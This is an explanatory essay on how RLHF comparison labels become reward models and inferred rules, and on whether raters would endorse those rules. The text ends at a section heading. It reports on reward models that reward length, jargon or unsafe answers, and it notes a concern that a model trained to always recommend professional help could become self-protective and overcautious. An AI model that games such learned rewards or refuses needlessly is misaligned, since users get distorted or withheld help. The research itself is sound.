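# Would annotators endorse the rules inferred from their own choices?

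## How comparison labels become a rule that a rater can read

Companies that build chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude start with a language model, a program trained to continue text, and then train it further so that its answers suit its users. Much of this further training has relied on human choices. An annotator, or rater, reads two answers to the same prompt and picks the better one, and the record of that pick is called a comparison label. The company collects labels from many annotators, covering many thousands of pairs, and uses them to adjust the model. This method is called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF).

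A comparison label records which answer a rater chose, but not why. Someone who picks the longer of two answers may like length, may like a fact that only the longer one included, or may have stopped reading halfway. Researchers have written software that takes a set of labels and produces an inferred rule, which is a general statement that predicts those labels, such as "prefer the longer answer". One such method, Inverse Constitutional AI, compresses a set of choices into a short list of principles. Raters can read and dispute an inferred rule, which nobody can do with the billions of numbers inside a trained model. Researchers can therefore ask the people who made the choices whether they accept the rule.

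### From a choice to a score

In *Lecture 2* of a course on RLHF, the AI researcher Nathan Lambert gives an example of a label. The prompt asks for one sentence on why the sky is blue. One answer names Rayleigh scattering and explains that air molecules scatter the shorter, blue wavelengths more. The other mentions light interacting with "the atmosphere and stuff". The rater picks the answer about scattering, and the pair goes into the dataset with that answer marked "chosen" and the other "rejected".

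Raters often record more than which answer they prefer. Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* describes early work at the AI company Anthropic in which raters marked the strength of each preference on an eight-point scale and had room for notes on the conversation. Developers then reduced the marks to chosen or rejected before training. The chosen answer only has to be better than the alternative, so both may be wrong. Raters also work from detailed instructions that the company writes, so a choice can reflect their reading of the instructions as much as their own taste.

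The labels train a second model, the reward model, which takes a prompt and an answer and returns a single number, the answer's score. Nobody tells it what the right score is. It has only the picks to learn from, and a formula that the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952 connects the two. If r(A) and r(B) are the scores of answers A and B, then

P(A preferred to B) = 1/(1 + exp(-(r(A) - r(B))))

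Suppose the reward model gives A a score of 2.1 and B a score of 1.0. The difference is 1.1, and exp(-1.1) is about 0.33, so the formula gives the chance that a rater picks A as 1/1.33, or about 75%. Equal scores give 50%. Scores of 102.1 and 101.0 would also give 75% because the formula uses only the difference, so a score is meaningful only in comparison with another score.

Training adjusts the scores to fit the rater's picks. For each label, the computer takes the probability that the current scores give to the rater's actual pick and calculates a penalty, which is minus the logarithm of that probability. With the scores above, the penalty is 0.29 if the rater picked A and 1.39 if the rater picked B. The computer then slightly adjusts the model's internal numbers to reduce the total penalty. *Nemotron-Cascade* (2025) used this method on an open language model of 72 billion parameters,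 with an added layer that outputs one number. It trained on each human comparison once and reports that longer training gave worse results.

That number reflects whatever helped to predict the picks. In *Lecture 8* of the same course, Lambert lists helpfulness, honesty, tone, format and length, along with the rater's culture and the interface they used. He calls the formula a useful approximation, not a law of nature.

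### From a score to behaviour

Once the reward model is ready, training no longer needs the raters. The language model writes answers to many prompts, the reward model scores them, and an algorithm adjusts the language model so that high-scoring answers become more likely. On its own, this process can drift into odd text that happens to score well. Developers therefore subtract a penalty from the score, which grows as the model's answers move away from those of the model they started with. A constant, β, sets the weight of this penalty, and a larger β keeps the model closer to its starting point.

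Some developers begin from written principles. In *Constitutional AI* (2022), researchers at Anthropic trained an assistant to avoid harmful answers using a short list of principles, which they called a constitution, instead of human labels for harm. *Institutional AI* (2026) describes how they used the list in training. The model drafts an answer to a provocative prompt, criticises the draft against the principles and revises it, and the revisions become training examples. Later the model produces two answers to a prompt, A and B, and an AI judge is given both with one principle drawn at random. The probabilities that the judge assigns to "A" and "B" become the label.

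Both methods use comparisons. In RLHF, people choose between responses and someone has to infer the rule from their choices, whereas with a constitution, someone writes the rule first and software uses it to choose. Among other things, the Anthropic researchers wanted to make the governing principles visible and to change them without collecting new labels. *Specific versus General Principles for Constitutional AI* (2023) tested a less detailed constitution, based only on doing what is "best for humanity". It discouraged unwanted traits well, though slightly less well than specific principles did.

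In January 2026, Anthropic replaced its list of principles with a long constitution that explains its reasons, and it has its Claude models use that document to rank possible responses for training. According to Anthropic's Transparency Hub (2026), the company trained Claude Sonnet 5.5, released in September 2026, towards the values in the constitution, on a mix of data that may include user feedback. Lambert notes that outsiders do not know the balance between human and AI labels in the latest models.

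### What people choose and what they say

Economists distinguish between revealed preferences, which are what a person's choices imply they prefer, and stated preferences, which are what the person says they prefer or consider important. A shopper who praises the local bakery but buys supermarket bread has a stated preference for the bakery and a revealed preference for the supermarket. RLHF is a revealed-preference method because it trains on raters' choices and ignores their explanations. A constitution is closer to a stated preference, though usually the company's rather than the rater's.

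The theory behind treating choices as a score comes from John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern, who proved in the 1940s that if a person's preferences meet a few consistency conditions, a single numerical scale can represent them. Lambert argues that essentially none of those conditions hold for raters, whose preferences drift during the work and shift with the framing of the question. He also cites the economists Amartya Sen, who argued in 1973 that choice and preference are different things, and Albert Hirschman, who observed in 1984 that people have preferences about their own preferences, as when a smoker wishes not to want cigarettes. A rater could similarly like long answers but wish not to.

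### A rater who picks the longer answer

Take an invented rater who has judged 40 pairs of answers and picked the longer one in 30 of them. Coin flips would produce a tilt that strong towards length only about once in nine hundred tries. Asked what makes an answer good, this rater says that it should be accurate and complete, and does not mention length. Software then reads the 40 labels and returns the rule "prefer longer answers". The rater might respond in any of four ways:

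- Accept the rule. Longer answers do tend to be better, the rater says, and a model that writes at length is welcome. The labels can go into training as they stand.
- Reject the rule and call the choices mistakes. The rater was skimming and took length as a sign of effort. Some of the 30 labels then record an error, and a model that trains on them will learn it.
- Reject the rule and keep the choices. Each pick was right for its own prompt, but it does not follow that length should decide the next one. There is nothing incoherent in this: a judge can stand by thirty verdicts and still oppose the statute that somebody drafts from them. The developer would keep the labels and collect more pairs in which the longer answer is the worse one.
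- Say that the rule misdescribes the reason. The rater was picking complete answers, and complete answers run long. That is a factual claim about the rater's own mind, and it could be false.

The rater's stated wish is also vague, so it isn't a fixed standard for judging the choices. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Human Preferences in RLHF is a Social Science Problem*, point out that "helpful" means informative to one rater, emotionally supportive to another and actionable to a third. "Complete" may be ambiguous too, and some people may take it to mean long. Some choices may not reflect a settled preference either, so a rater who later calls them mistakes may well be right. In PRISM, a dataset of people's ratings of chatbot answers, Ghafouri and colleagues looked at pairs of prompts with much the same meaning and found scores at least 15 points apart in about a fifth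 of them. Over a quarter of the annotators had at least one such pair.

### Prediction, cause and endorsement

It is easy to confuse three questions: whether the rule predicts the rater's choices, whether it caused them, and whether the rater thinks it should govern them.

Prediction is the simplest to check. In the invented case, the rule matches 30 of 40 picks, or 75%, but the software used those picks to write the rule. A fair test measures held-out accuracy, the share of picks the rule gets right on comparisons that weren't used to write it. This figure could still be high for a rater who never noticed length but preferred more complete answers, if those were usually the longer ones.

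To find out whether length causes raters to prefer an answer, researchers have to change the length and leave the rest alone. Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025), in *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, did this for five features of AI text: length, list formatting, jargon, flattery and vagueness. They had a language model rewrite answers to exaggerate one feature while keeping the content close to the original. For each feature, they collected three human judgements on each of 100 altered pairs. They also had four reward models score the altered pairs.

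The jargon results show how much a feature's power to predict choices can differ from its effect on them. In a sample of the human labels used to train those reward models, when only one of the two answers contained jargon, raters chose it 54.4% of the time, barely more than chance. On the altered pairs, the reward models disagreed with the human majority more than half the time. Across all five features, the presence of a feature correlated at +0.36 with the reward models' picks and at -0.12 with the human picks. The reward models had apparently learned to reward features that people mildly disliked in isolation. This is good evidence about causes, but the people who judged the altered pairs may not have been the ones who produced the training labels, and the experiment measured only their picks, not whether they would endorse a rule about jargon.

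A person endorses a rule if, after seeing it, they accept that it should govern the choices in question. How well a rule predicts a rater's choices doesn't determine whether the rater endorses it. Length might drive all of the invented rater's picks, and the rater could be embarrassed to learn this. Or the rater might sincerely endorse "prefer accurate answers" even though that rule predicts the picks poorly, because checking facts takes time and the rater seldom did it. The rater may also revise both the rule and some of the old picks until they fit together, a state philosophers call reflective equilibrium.

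### Why the answer matters for training

A disagreement about what the 40 labels mean can do harm because a reward model applies whatever pattern it finds in them to every answer it scores, including answers to prompts the rater never saw. The training that follows can then make a mild tendency extreme.

Suppose that a reward model learns only from the invented rater and notices only which answer is longer. The score gap that best fits 30 picks of the longer answer out of 40 is the natural logarithm of 3, about 1.1, the same gap as in the earlier example. *Reward Bias Substitution* (Lamparth, Fein and colleagues, 2026) gives the standard result that training run to its optimum multiplies each answer's original probability by exp(r/β), where r is the answer's score. If the starting model is equally likely to write the long answer or the short one, then with β at 1 the trained model favours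 the long answer by 3 to 1, the same ratio as the rater's picks. With β at 0.5 the odds are 9 to 1. With β at 0.1 they are 59,049 to 1, so the trained model would almost never write the short answer, even though the rater picked it 10 times out of 40.

These odds are an illustration, since real reward models use more than one feature and training stops short of the optimum, but the direction of the effect is realistic. *A Long Way to Go* (2023) found, in experiments on three datasets, that RLHF relied to a surprising extent on making answers longer. A narrow lesson may also spread into other behaviour. In *Claude's Constitution*, Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues (2026) worry that a model trained always to recommend professional help in emotional conversations, even when this does not serve the person, could generalise into one that cares more about covering itself than about the person's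 needs.

A developer who hears that raters reject "prefer longer answers" might simply subtract points for length. Lamparth and colleagues tried that on a small language model. The answers became shorter, but the model also became overconfident and less accurate on open-ended factual questions, while its accuracy on multiple-choice questions did not change. When they trained the model without the length penalty, its confidence and accuracy did not change. Their explanation is that many different scoring rules fit the same comparisons, so when a developer blocks one feature, training favors correlated features more strongly. They reviewed 30 published attempts to remove such biases and found none that reported enough evidence to rule this out. A bare "no" from the invented rater would therefore be of limited use to the developer, who also needs to know which of the rater's 30 choices still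 stand and what the rater was looking for in them.

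## Rules extracted from feedback datasets, and why choices do not settle them

Before anyone can ask a rater about "prefer longer answers", somebody has to get that rule out of the labels. Findeis, Hüllermeier and colleagues (2024), in *Inverse Constitutional AI*, treat this as a compression problem. Constitutional AI starts from written principles and produces labels. They start from labels and look for the short list of principles that best allows a language model to reproduce them:

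maximise agreement(original labels, labels produced by following list c), where c has at most n principles

Agreement is the percentage of pairs on which the two sets of labels match, so it does not measure what the raters had in mind.

### Five steps from labels to rules

The method works as follows:

1. Propose. The software gives a language model one pair of answers and the rater's pick, and prompts it for rules of ten words or fewer that might explain the pick, such as "select the more polite output". It does this for every pair.
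2. Cluster. Many proposals are near copies of each other. The software turns each one into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents a text's meaning, and groups the rules whose numbers lie close together.
3. Remove duplicates. It keeps one rule from each group, drawn at random.
4. Test. For each surviving rule and each pair, a language model works out which answer the rule favours, or marks the rule as irrelevant. The software compares the result with the rater's pick and counts hits and misses.
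5. Keep the best. It drops the rules that don't help, along with those that apply to fewer than 10% of pairs. It ranks the others by hits minus misses and keeps the top few, usually five.

The method depends mainly on testing the rules. When the researchers skipped steps 4 and 5 and drew rules at random from the clusters, agreement on one dataset fell from 66% to 41%. A language model's guess about why someone chose an answer is unreliable until it is checked against that person's other choices.

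Findeis and colleagues first tried the method on invented data where they knew the rules: prefer cats to dogs, green to blue, and lemon ice cream to raspberry. A model following the extracted rules reproduced 87% of the 30 labels, compared with 38% when it chose the "best" answer. The extracted rules often closely matched the planted ones, so the method can find rules that did produce the labels.

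Human labels are harder to interpret. AlpacaEval is a set of 648 comparisons, each judged by four people. The researchers extracted rules from 65 pairs and tested them on 65 others. With the rules, the language model GPT-4o matched 68% of the majority labels. Without them, it matched 73%, because it could already predict fairly well what people like. High accuracy on held-out pairs is therefore weak evidence for the particular rules on the list. When the researchers reversed every label, the model matched 27% without rules and 66% with them. The rules clearly carry information about the labels, but the clearer evidence for this comes from reversed labels, which represent preferences that nobody held.

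For a larger test, they generated 400 candidate rules, selected by hand those that looked like biases, and ran them on about 13,000 comparisons. The comparisons came from AlpacaEval, PRISM and Chatbot Arena (later called LMArena), a public website where visitors vote between the answers of two chatbots. The table shows how often each rule matched the pick in pairs where it applied, with the share of pairs where it applied in brackets.

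| Select the answer that... | AlpacaEval | Chatbot Arena | PRISM |
|---|---|---|---|
| is overly lengthy and lacks brevity | 52% (80%) | 57% (97%) | 58% (97%) |
| provides a numbered list format | 73% (12%) | 62% (46%) | 72% (18%) |
| presents a definitive stance without nuance | 59% (11%) | 57% (11%) | 49% (31%) |
| emphasizes neutrality over providing information | 50% (2%) | 41% (10%) | 58% (46%) |
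| is overly general and vague | 30% (16%) | 27% (10%) | 26% (23%) |

Most of these figures are close to 50%. Over thousands of comparisons, 57% shows a real tendency to choose longer responses, but a rule with that accuracy mispredicts 43 of every 100 choices, so a rater could reasonably say it doesn't describe them.

The wording of the rules is also a problem. By default, step 1 of the method uses two prompts, one of which tells the language model that the selection was meant to find bad answers and asks for rules that name a bad trait. This helps expose biases, but a rule such as "overly lengthy" already contains a judgement, and hardly anyone would endorse choosing an answer that is too long. The same people might accept "gives more detail", which could fit many of the same picks. Anyone who shows such rules to raters would need to reword them neutrally first, or they would learn very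 little from a rejection.

Findeis and colleagues write that a well-performing constitution is "rarely unique", since quite different lists can reproduce the labels equally well, and that a rule's fit doesn't prove the rater used it. When they ran their method six times on random samples of AlpacaEval, three runs produced principles favouring verbose or redundant answers, and one list included a principle favouring concise ones. Their software displays a warning about these limits every time it generates a constitution.

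The researchers also extracted personal constitutions for two Chatbot Arena users, which is closer to the case of a single rater. Using three rules extracted from each user's own labels raised agreement from 83% to 93% for a user with 12 labels, and from 89% to 94% for a user with 9. Averaged over six runs, these gains amount to about one extra label for the first user and half a label for the second. The researchers also scored the rules on the same labels that had produced them, so the results are far too little evidence to tell either person what they prefer.

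### Starting from the differences between answers

Movva, Milli and colleagues (2026), in *What's in My Human Feedback?*, start with the answers and use the labels only at the end, without asking a language model to guess anyone's reasons. They convert each answer into an embedding of 1,536 numbers, then subtract one answer's embedding from the other's to record how the two differ. Because the difference can't be read directly, they pass it through a sparse autoencoder.

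A sparse autoencoder is a small neural network that describes a long list of numbers using a few features from a larger set. This one had 32 features and could use only about four of them for a typical pair. It learned to reconstruct the original difference from those four as accurately as possible. Under that limit, a feature tends to represent one recurring contrast, such as emojis versus no emojis. Its value is positive if the first answer has more of the trait and negative if the second does.

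A language model then reads five pairs in which a feature is strong and writes a short description of the feature. To check the description, another model applies it to 300 more pairs, and the researchers keep the feature only if the results correlate with its actual values. About 20 of the 32 features passed in an average dataset. The mean correlation was 0.33, so the descriptions match the features only loosely, and a rater who accepted or rejected a description would be judging the description more than the feature itself.

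Only then do the raters' picks come in. For each feature, the researchers fit

P(A preferred to B) = σ(a + b·z + c·d)

where z is the feature's value, d is the difference in word count, and σ is the same S-shaped curve that turns score gaps into probabilities in a reward model. The number b measures how strongly the feature goes with being chosen when the length gap is held fixed. On average, the features recovered about two thirds of the improvement over guessing that a full reward model achieved.

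A dataset can reveal a preference only about traits on which its answers differ. In PRISM, 21 models wrote the answers, which differed in tone and in whether the model engaged with the question at all. In Community Alignment, a single model wrote four answers to each prompt with instructions to express diverse values, and the answers differed more in content. If no two answers differ in how much they respect religious tradition, for example, no rule about tradition can be inferred from the labels, however much the raters care about it.

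### Refusals, sustainability and lists

Movva and colleagues applied the method to seven datasets, after removing questions with objectively correct answers. The strongest pattern in LMArena was that answers refusing the user's request were 31 percentage points less likely to win. In the pairs where this feature was strongest, the researchers found answers that correctly refused toxic requests, often set against an alternative with unsafe content. Raters in HH-RLHF, a dataset from Anthropic, leaned the other way, and answers that engaged with a violent or illegal request were 14 points less likely to win. But raters for part of HH-RLHF were asked to choose the less harmful answer, while LMArena visitors voted on answers to their own prompts.

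In Community Alignment, answers that emphasised environmental sustainability were 34 points less likely to win. The researchers read the pairs and found that sustainability was irrelevant to the prompts. Dislike of environmentalism seems an unlikely explanation, since 75% of these raters placed themselves in the political centre or on the left. Someone who asked for restaurant tips and got a paragraph on eco-friendly dining could stand by their choice and still reject a rule against mentioning sustainability. The researchers warn that a reward model could apply this pattern to prompts where the environment matters.

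Pooling labels also makes endorsement harder to test. Raters in Community Alignment strongly preferred lists to paragraphs overall, but an estimated 18% of them preferred paragraphs. If one of those 18% rejected the rule "prefer lists", it would mean only that the rule came from other people's choices.

### Removing a pattern by relabelling

Movva and colleagues used the LMArena refusals to test whether a developer can remove an unwanted rule by changing the feedback data. They reversed the labels on the 1,000 comparisons where the refusal feature was most active, so that the refusal became the chosen answer. They then trained one reward model on the original labels and others on the altered ones, and scored them on RewardBench 2, a standard test for reward models.

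On the safety questions, the model trained on the original labels was right 8.9% of the time, compared with 25% for guessing, so it had learned to prefer unsafe answers. Training with 1,000 labels reversed raised accuracy to 46.2%. Scores on the rest of the test, including mathematics and following instructions, stayed within the margin of error. Reversing those labels also changed LMArena's chatbot rankings. Claude 3.5 Sonnet gained 112 points on the site's rating scale, enough to overtake Gemini 1.5 Pro, and 16 of 30 models moved by at least 50 points.

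This is persuasive as engineering. The researchers used a readable rule to find the labels behind it, and changing those labels changed the model. But the researchers decided that the votes were wrong, calling them "misaligned", and the people who cast them had no say. Some of them may have been testing the chatbots for fun and would agree that a public model should refuse. Others might well endorse "don't refuse me" as a rule. A developer has good reason to overrule people who want help with illegal acts, because other people bear the harm, but that reason would hold even if every voter endorsed the rule.

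Neither study showed the raters the rules. Movva and colleagues asked three outside machine-learning researchers to review 47 of the features, and the researchers found all 47 interpretable and 41 helpful. Community Alignment includes raters' written explanations for some picks, so Movva and colleagues also had a language model judge whether each of 5,000 explanations mentioned any of the four features most active in that pair. It found a match for 60.4% of them, compared with 33.3% when the four features were drawn from the inactive ones. The features clearly overlap with what raters say about their choices, but about four in ten explanations matched none of the four, and a match shows only that the rater mentioned the trait, not that they agreed it should decide future cases. *From Weights to Words* (2026), which also puts a preference model's inferences into plain language, did measure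 endorsement and reports that people's written feedback consistently raised it.

The two extraction methods also find different patterns in the same labels. Movva and colleagues took the top ten features from each method on five datasets. Of the 50 features from their own method, 43 were statistically significant predictors of the annotators' choices, compared with 28 of the 50 from Inverse Constitutional AI, which missed the pattern against refusals. When they put both sets into one model, 34 of their own features and 21 of the others remained significant. Each method therefore found real regularities that the other missed, so an annotator's impression of their own labels would depend on which method the developer used.

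### Two rules for the same 40 picks

Labels can leave the matter open even in a simple case, such as that of the invented rater who picked the longer answer in 30 of 40 pairs. Suppose the longer answer was also more complete in 28 of the pairs, and the rater picked it in 23 of them. In the other 12 pairs, the shorter answer was more complete, and the rater picked the longer one 7 times.

| | Pairs | Picked the longer | Picked the more complete |
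|---|---|---|---|
| Longer answer is more complete | 28 | 23 | 23 |
| Shorter answer is more complete | 12 | 7 | 5 |
| Total | 40 | 30 | 28 |

The rule "prefer the longer answer" predicts 30 of the rater's picks, and "prefer the more complete answer" predicts 28. The rater would be embarrassed by the rule about length and happy with the one about completeness. Only the 12 pairs on which the rules disagree can help decide between them, and the length rule predicts 7 of those picks correctly. If the rater had picked at random on those pairs, the length rule would still have predicted 7 or more about 39% of the time. If the rater had gone the other way on one of those 7, the rules would have tied at 29.

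An extraction program still has to report something. Length scores 20 on hits minus misses and completeness scores 16, so a one-rule list ranked by that score would contain only length. If the clustering step had put the two rules in the same group, a random draw would have decided which one the rater saw.

A reward model that uses only these two traits would fit the 12 disputed pairs with odds of 7 to 5 in favour of the longer, less complete answer. Training to the optimum with β at 0.1 would magnify those odds, as in the earlier example, to about 29 to 1. With a 6–6 split, the trained model would have had no preference, and with a 5–7 split, it would have favoured the more complete answer by about 29 to 1. Changing two of the rater's 40 picks would therefore be enough to replace a model they would reject with one they would welcome.

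Collecting more labels of the same kind would take a lot of work. If the rater really does prefer the longer answer in 7 out of 12 disputed pairs, a developer would need about 280 disputed pairs for an 80% chance of distinguishing that from an even split at the usual 5% significance level. Since only 12 of every 40 pairs are disputed, the rater would have to judge more than 900 pairs. Writing pairs in which the longer answer is the less complete one would take much less work. Even then, a third trait that nobody thought to separate, such as confidence, might explain the choices as well as length or completeness does.

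### A flurk in a glooben

A real comparison from the dataset HelpSteer2, quoted in *Beyond Preferences* (Bell, Neubauer da Costa Schertel et al., 2026), shows the same difficulty. The user announces a "flurk" in their "glooben", neither of which is a real word. One answer apologises for not speaking "whatever language that is" and asks the user to rephrase in English. The other, which is longer, names the two words it can't interpret and asks for more context. The rater preferred the longer answer.

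The rater's written reason was about tone. The shorter answer came across as "a little snarky" and the request for English seemed dismissive, while the longer answer was more open to what might have been a playful message. Most people who saw only the label would guess that the rater wanted detail, and a language model might well propose that as the rule. Bell and colleagues conclude that labels aren't enough to identify principles, since raters can make the same pick for unrelated or even conflicting reasons. They therefore extract rules from raters' written reasons as well as their picks, which they call Grounded Constitutional AI.

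The rater's written reason helps a developer a good deal here, because "be longer" and "don't be dismissive" would train quite different models. But it doesn't prove which rule the rater followed, since they might have written the same explanation if length had influenced them without their noticing.

### Preferences about the whole pattern

The problem so far has been that two rules agree on too many pairs. Other rules can't show up in any pair, because they concern the combined result of many decisions. *Internal Pluralism and the Limits of Pairwise Comparisons* (Flanigan and Si, 2026) explains this mathematically.

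They start with a person who has several priorities for how an automated system should behave. Each priority j gives a score u_j(F) to a complete decision rule F, which specifies an output for every possible input. Each also has a weight w_j, and the weights sum to 1. A comparison question takes one input and asks whether the output there should be y or y′. To see what priority j implies, hold the system's behaviour everywhere else fixed and change only this output:

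gap_j = u_j(F with y here) − u_j(F with y′ here)

Flanigan and Si call a priority perfectly separable if the gap is the same whatever the system does elsewhere, as with "Help my family." They call it inseparable if the gap can be positive or negative depending on the other decisions. The question doesn't include those decisions, so the person has to combine the possibilities somehow, perhaps by averaging. Flanigan and Si prove that the Bradley–Terry formula, which reward models rely on, corresponds to the special case in which every priority is perfectly separable and the person is never undecided.

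One of their examples involves two recipients and two goods. Call the recipients Ana and Ben, and the goods two equal parcels of aid. The person answering the questions is related to Ana but cares mostly about equality, with a weight of 0.9 on equality and 0.1 on family. Equality scores 1 if Ana and Ben get a parcel each and 0 if one of them gets both. Family scores 1 if Ana gets both, 0.5 if they split them and 0 if Ben gets both. The totals are:

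- a parcel each: 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 0.5 = 0.95
- both to Ana: 0.9 × 0 + 0.1 × 1 = 0.10
- both to Ben: 0

This person is now asked who should get the first parcel. Giving it to whichever of Ana and Ben will not get the second scores 1 higher on equality. Averaged over the two possibilities, the equality scores for Ana and Ben are the same, so the small preference for family decides and the person picks Ana. The person picks Ana for the second parcel for the same reason. A program that learns from these two labels will infer "give to the family member", which fits both picks, and will give both parcels to Ana. By the person's own standards, that outcome is worth 0.10 when 0.95 was available.

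More data can't fix this. Flanigan and Si prove that when a priority cancels out exactly, as equality does here, comparisons can't reveal its weight. Even if the person answers every question infinitely often, any weight from zero up to just short of 1 is compatible with the same answers, apart from differences in how noisy they are. A person who remembered their first answer might give the second parcel to Ben. But the labels would then appear inconsistent when a program treats each pair separately, and the program might discount the second pick as noise.

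The priority cancels out exactly only in a symmetrical case. In other cases it affects the labels, but in a misleading way. Suppose the person wants Ana to get 55% of the aid and Ben 45%, and scores each outcome by minus the sum of the squared distances from those targets. A split scores 0.60 better than giving both parcels to Ben and 0.40 better than giving both to Ana. Averaged over where the other parcel goes, giving either parcel to Ana rather than Ben therefore improves the score by 0.10. The labels again imply that Ana should get everything, although the person wants something close to an even split.

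Most of the paper's examples are about allocating scarce goods, where it is easy to see how decisions add up. The model also covers chatbots, with prompts as inputs and answers as outputs, and similar wishes are easy to imagine there. A rater may want a chatbot's examples of engineers to include women as often as men, which is no reason to prefer a woman in any particular answer. The invented rater may want most answers to be long and some to be short. If so, they could defend all 40 picks and still reject every rule of the form "prefer the answer that...", because they care about the mix.

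### Choices made without a decision

Even when each priority can be inferred from a single pair of answers, priorities may conflict. In *AI Alignment at Your Discretion*, Buyl, Khalaf and colleagues (2025) imagine a user who feels tired and can't concentrate. A chatbot could aim for medical accuracy, refer the user to a doctor or try to calm them down. Raters who rank these aims differently will prefer different answers, and the label doesn't record the ranking. Buyl and colleagues compare raters to judges, who also weigh competing principles but work under a system of review. In two safety datasets, the researchers found that raters often weighed principles arbitrarily.

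Flanigan and Si add that a person may have no ranking to record. Their model keeps the weighted evidence for each option separate, with p for the first option and q for the second. If p + q is below a threshold, little is at stake and the person is indifferent. If p + q is above it, but the difference between p and q is less than a set fraction of the total, the person is in conflict. They are decided only when one side clearly outweighs the other. Suppose p = 0.40, q = 0.35 and both thresholds are 0.25. The total of 0.75 is above the first threshold, but the difference of 0.05 is only about 7% of the total, so the person is in conflict. If they are forced to choose, their label looks the same as one from somebody who had no doubts.

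Some evidence suggests that people do feel conflicted when making such choices. Flanigan and Si reviewed 20 interview transcripts from an earlier study in which each participant made three choices between kidney patients. They looked for hedging, self-correction and open discomfort, and found at least one of these in 18 interviews. One participant said, "I wouldn't sleep well after making this decision." Rating chatbot answers is rarely as serious, so conflict may be less common there, but indifference is probably more common.

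To estimate the damage, they simulated people who had to choose even when undecided. Some flipped a coin, some followed their most important priority, and some favoured the candidate most like themselves. A learning program that treated every choice as a real preference misjudged the weights by 14% to 24% of the largest possible error. Compared with the best decisions, the ones it recommended lost only 0.5% to 2.6% on average, so a developer who checked only average performance would hardly notice the problem. In the worst case, they lost 17% to 39% of what was at stake.

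Letting people report that they couldn't decide worked much better. In one setting, after 100 questions, the error in the weights was 0.014 with such reports, on a scale that runs to 2. The error was 0.16 for a program trained on forced choices, even when those choices followed its assumptions exactly, and 0.34 for one that discarded undecided answers. The last result matters for rule extraction because Movva and colleagues left ties out when they estimated what raters preferred. But the simulated people reported their indecision accurately. Real raters paid by the task might press "can't decide" to save effort, which would shrink the advantage.

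Flanigan and Si propose a method for cases where comparisons carry enough information to recover the weights. People would describe in words how the system should and shouldn't behave. The program would turn these descriptions into scores, like the one for the 55–45 split, and use the person's choices to estimate the weights. Since the scores would reflect the person's aims, the program wouldn't treat a slight lean towards Ana as a wish to give her everything. It would also ask for reasons during the comparisons, and go back over earlier answers whenever a new priority came up. The person could then recognise and correct the resulting model, since it would consist of considerations they had named. The method can't recover the weight of a priority that cancels out exactly, as equality did for Ana and Ben, and Flanigan and Si say this would take a richer kind of question. They haven't tested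 the method on real people, and they acknowledge that translating a sentence such as "be fair to everyone" into a formula is the step most likely to go wrong.

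## What raters say matters compared with what they reward

Flanigan and Si's method requires people to name the considerations that matter to them, and psychologists have tested for decades how well people can do this. In policy capturing, a common tool for such tests, a researcher writes cases that vary in a few known respects, called cues, and a judge decides each case. The researcher then fits a regression, a formula that predicts the decisions by giving each cue a weight. Separately, the judge reports how much each cue mattered. The closer the reported weights are to the fitted ones, the better the judge's self-insight.

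Suppose a doctor reads invented case notes and estimates each patient's chance of having pneumonia. The formula that fits best might be

estimate (%) = 10 + 40 × fever + 15 × cough

where each cue is 1 if the patient has the symptom and 0 otherwise. A doctor who reports giving the two symptoms equal weight is mistaken about their own estimates. According to *Do physician outcome judgments and judgment biases contribute to inappropriate use of treatments?*, a plan for a study of this kind, such a formula predicts judgements accurately and shows which cues affected them, but doesn't necessarily describe what the doctor was thinking.

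The weights people say they give to different factors only partly match the weights inferred from their judgments, according to Chen, Zheng and Zhu (2026) in *Abstract Priorities, Concrete Rewards*. They cite Slovic and Lichtenstein's 1971 review, *Comparison of Bayesian and regression approaches to the study of information processing in judgment*, which covered a field that already had several hundred studies, and Natalia Karelaia and Robin Hogarth's 2008 meta-analysis of similar work.

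How closely people's stated weights match their choices varies widely. *Introspective access to value-based multi-attribute choice processes* found average correlations of 0.57 to 0.86, depending on the study, between the weights people reported and those fitted to their choices, where 1 would be a perfect match. A sample of decision scientists had predicted much less agreement. The match was weaker for parents choosing schools. In one study in *Parental rights or parental wrongs*, the weights implied by parents' choices had an average correlation of 0.39 with their ratings of importance. If the parents had followed their stated weights, 464 of their 2,828 choices (16%) would have been different, so even a poor account of one's own weights can lead to the same choice most of the time.

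These experiments compare reports and choices on a fixed list of attributes. A chatbot's answer has no such list, so a researcher has to decide what to measure, and that decision matters a great deal.

### Ratings of answers to the same prompt

*The PRISM Alignment Dataset* (Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues, 2024) records both what participants said mattered to them and how they rated models' answers. Participants first used sliders to show how important it was that an AI model be, for example, factual and informative. They then held about six conversations each. In each one, they wrote an opening prompt and rated every answer from up to four models on a scale from "Terrible" to "Perfect", recorded as a score from 1 to 100. Afterwards they gave reasons for preferring their favourite. Kirk and colleagues noted that these reasons correlated only weakly with the priorities in the survey.

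In October 2026, Chen and colleagues published a much closer analysis. It covers 1,396 participants, 29,347 answers to opening prompts, and the seven attributes that appear in both the survey and the later feedback: helpfulness, factuality, fluency, safety, diversity of viewpoints, creativity and fit with the participant's values. They compared answers only with other answers to the same prompt, using a model of the form

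rating = conversation baseline + sum of (weight × feature) + model effect + position effect + error

The baseline accounts for whatever the answers in a conversation share, such as the topic and how generously the rater scores. The model and position effects adjust for some chatbots being better liked than others and for where each answer appeared on the screen. The remaining terms estimate how ratings vary with 12 features of the text. Seven of these are proxies for the surveyed attributes, and the other five measure properties that the survey didn't cover. The table shows six of the 12.

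| Feature of the answer | Related survey item | Rating points per standard deviation |
|---|---|---|
| Length | none | +5.56 |
| Relevance to the prompt | helpful and relevant | +3.69 |
| Refusal or "as an AI" language | none | -2.14 |
| Lists and headings | none | +1.93 |
| Coherence | well-written and coherent | +1.58 |
| Phrases urging caution | safe | +0.05 |

A standard deviation here is a typical difference between answers to the same prompt. An answer that is one standard deviation longer than another is predicted to score 5.56 points more, if the two match on the other 11 features, come from equally well-liked models and occupy equally favourable positions. The standard error, a measure of the estimate's uncertainty, is 0.31, so chance is not a plausible explanation. But the gap between the best and worst answers in a typical conversation was 52 points, so length accounts for only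 a modest part of what raters rewarded.

PRISM's designers told the models to use no more than 50 words so that length would not affect the ratings. The median answer had 57 words, and length still had the strongest association with ratings of all 12 features. In later turns, when participants compared two answers from the same model, the figure for length was lower, at 1.84, but still clearly positive. Bharadwaj and colleagues rewrote answers to change only their length, but nobody did this with PRISM's answers, so the result remains an association.

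### Two ways to measure an attribute

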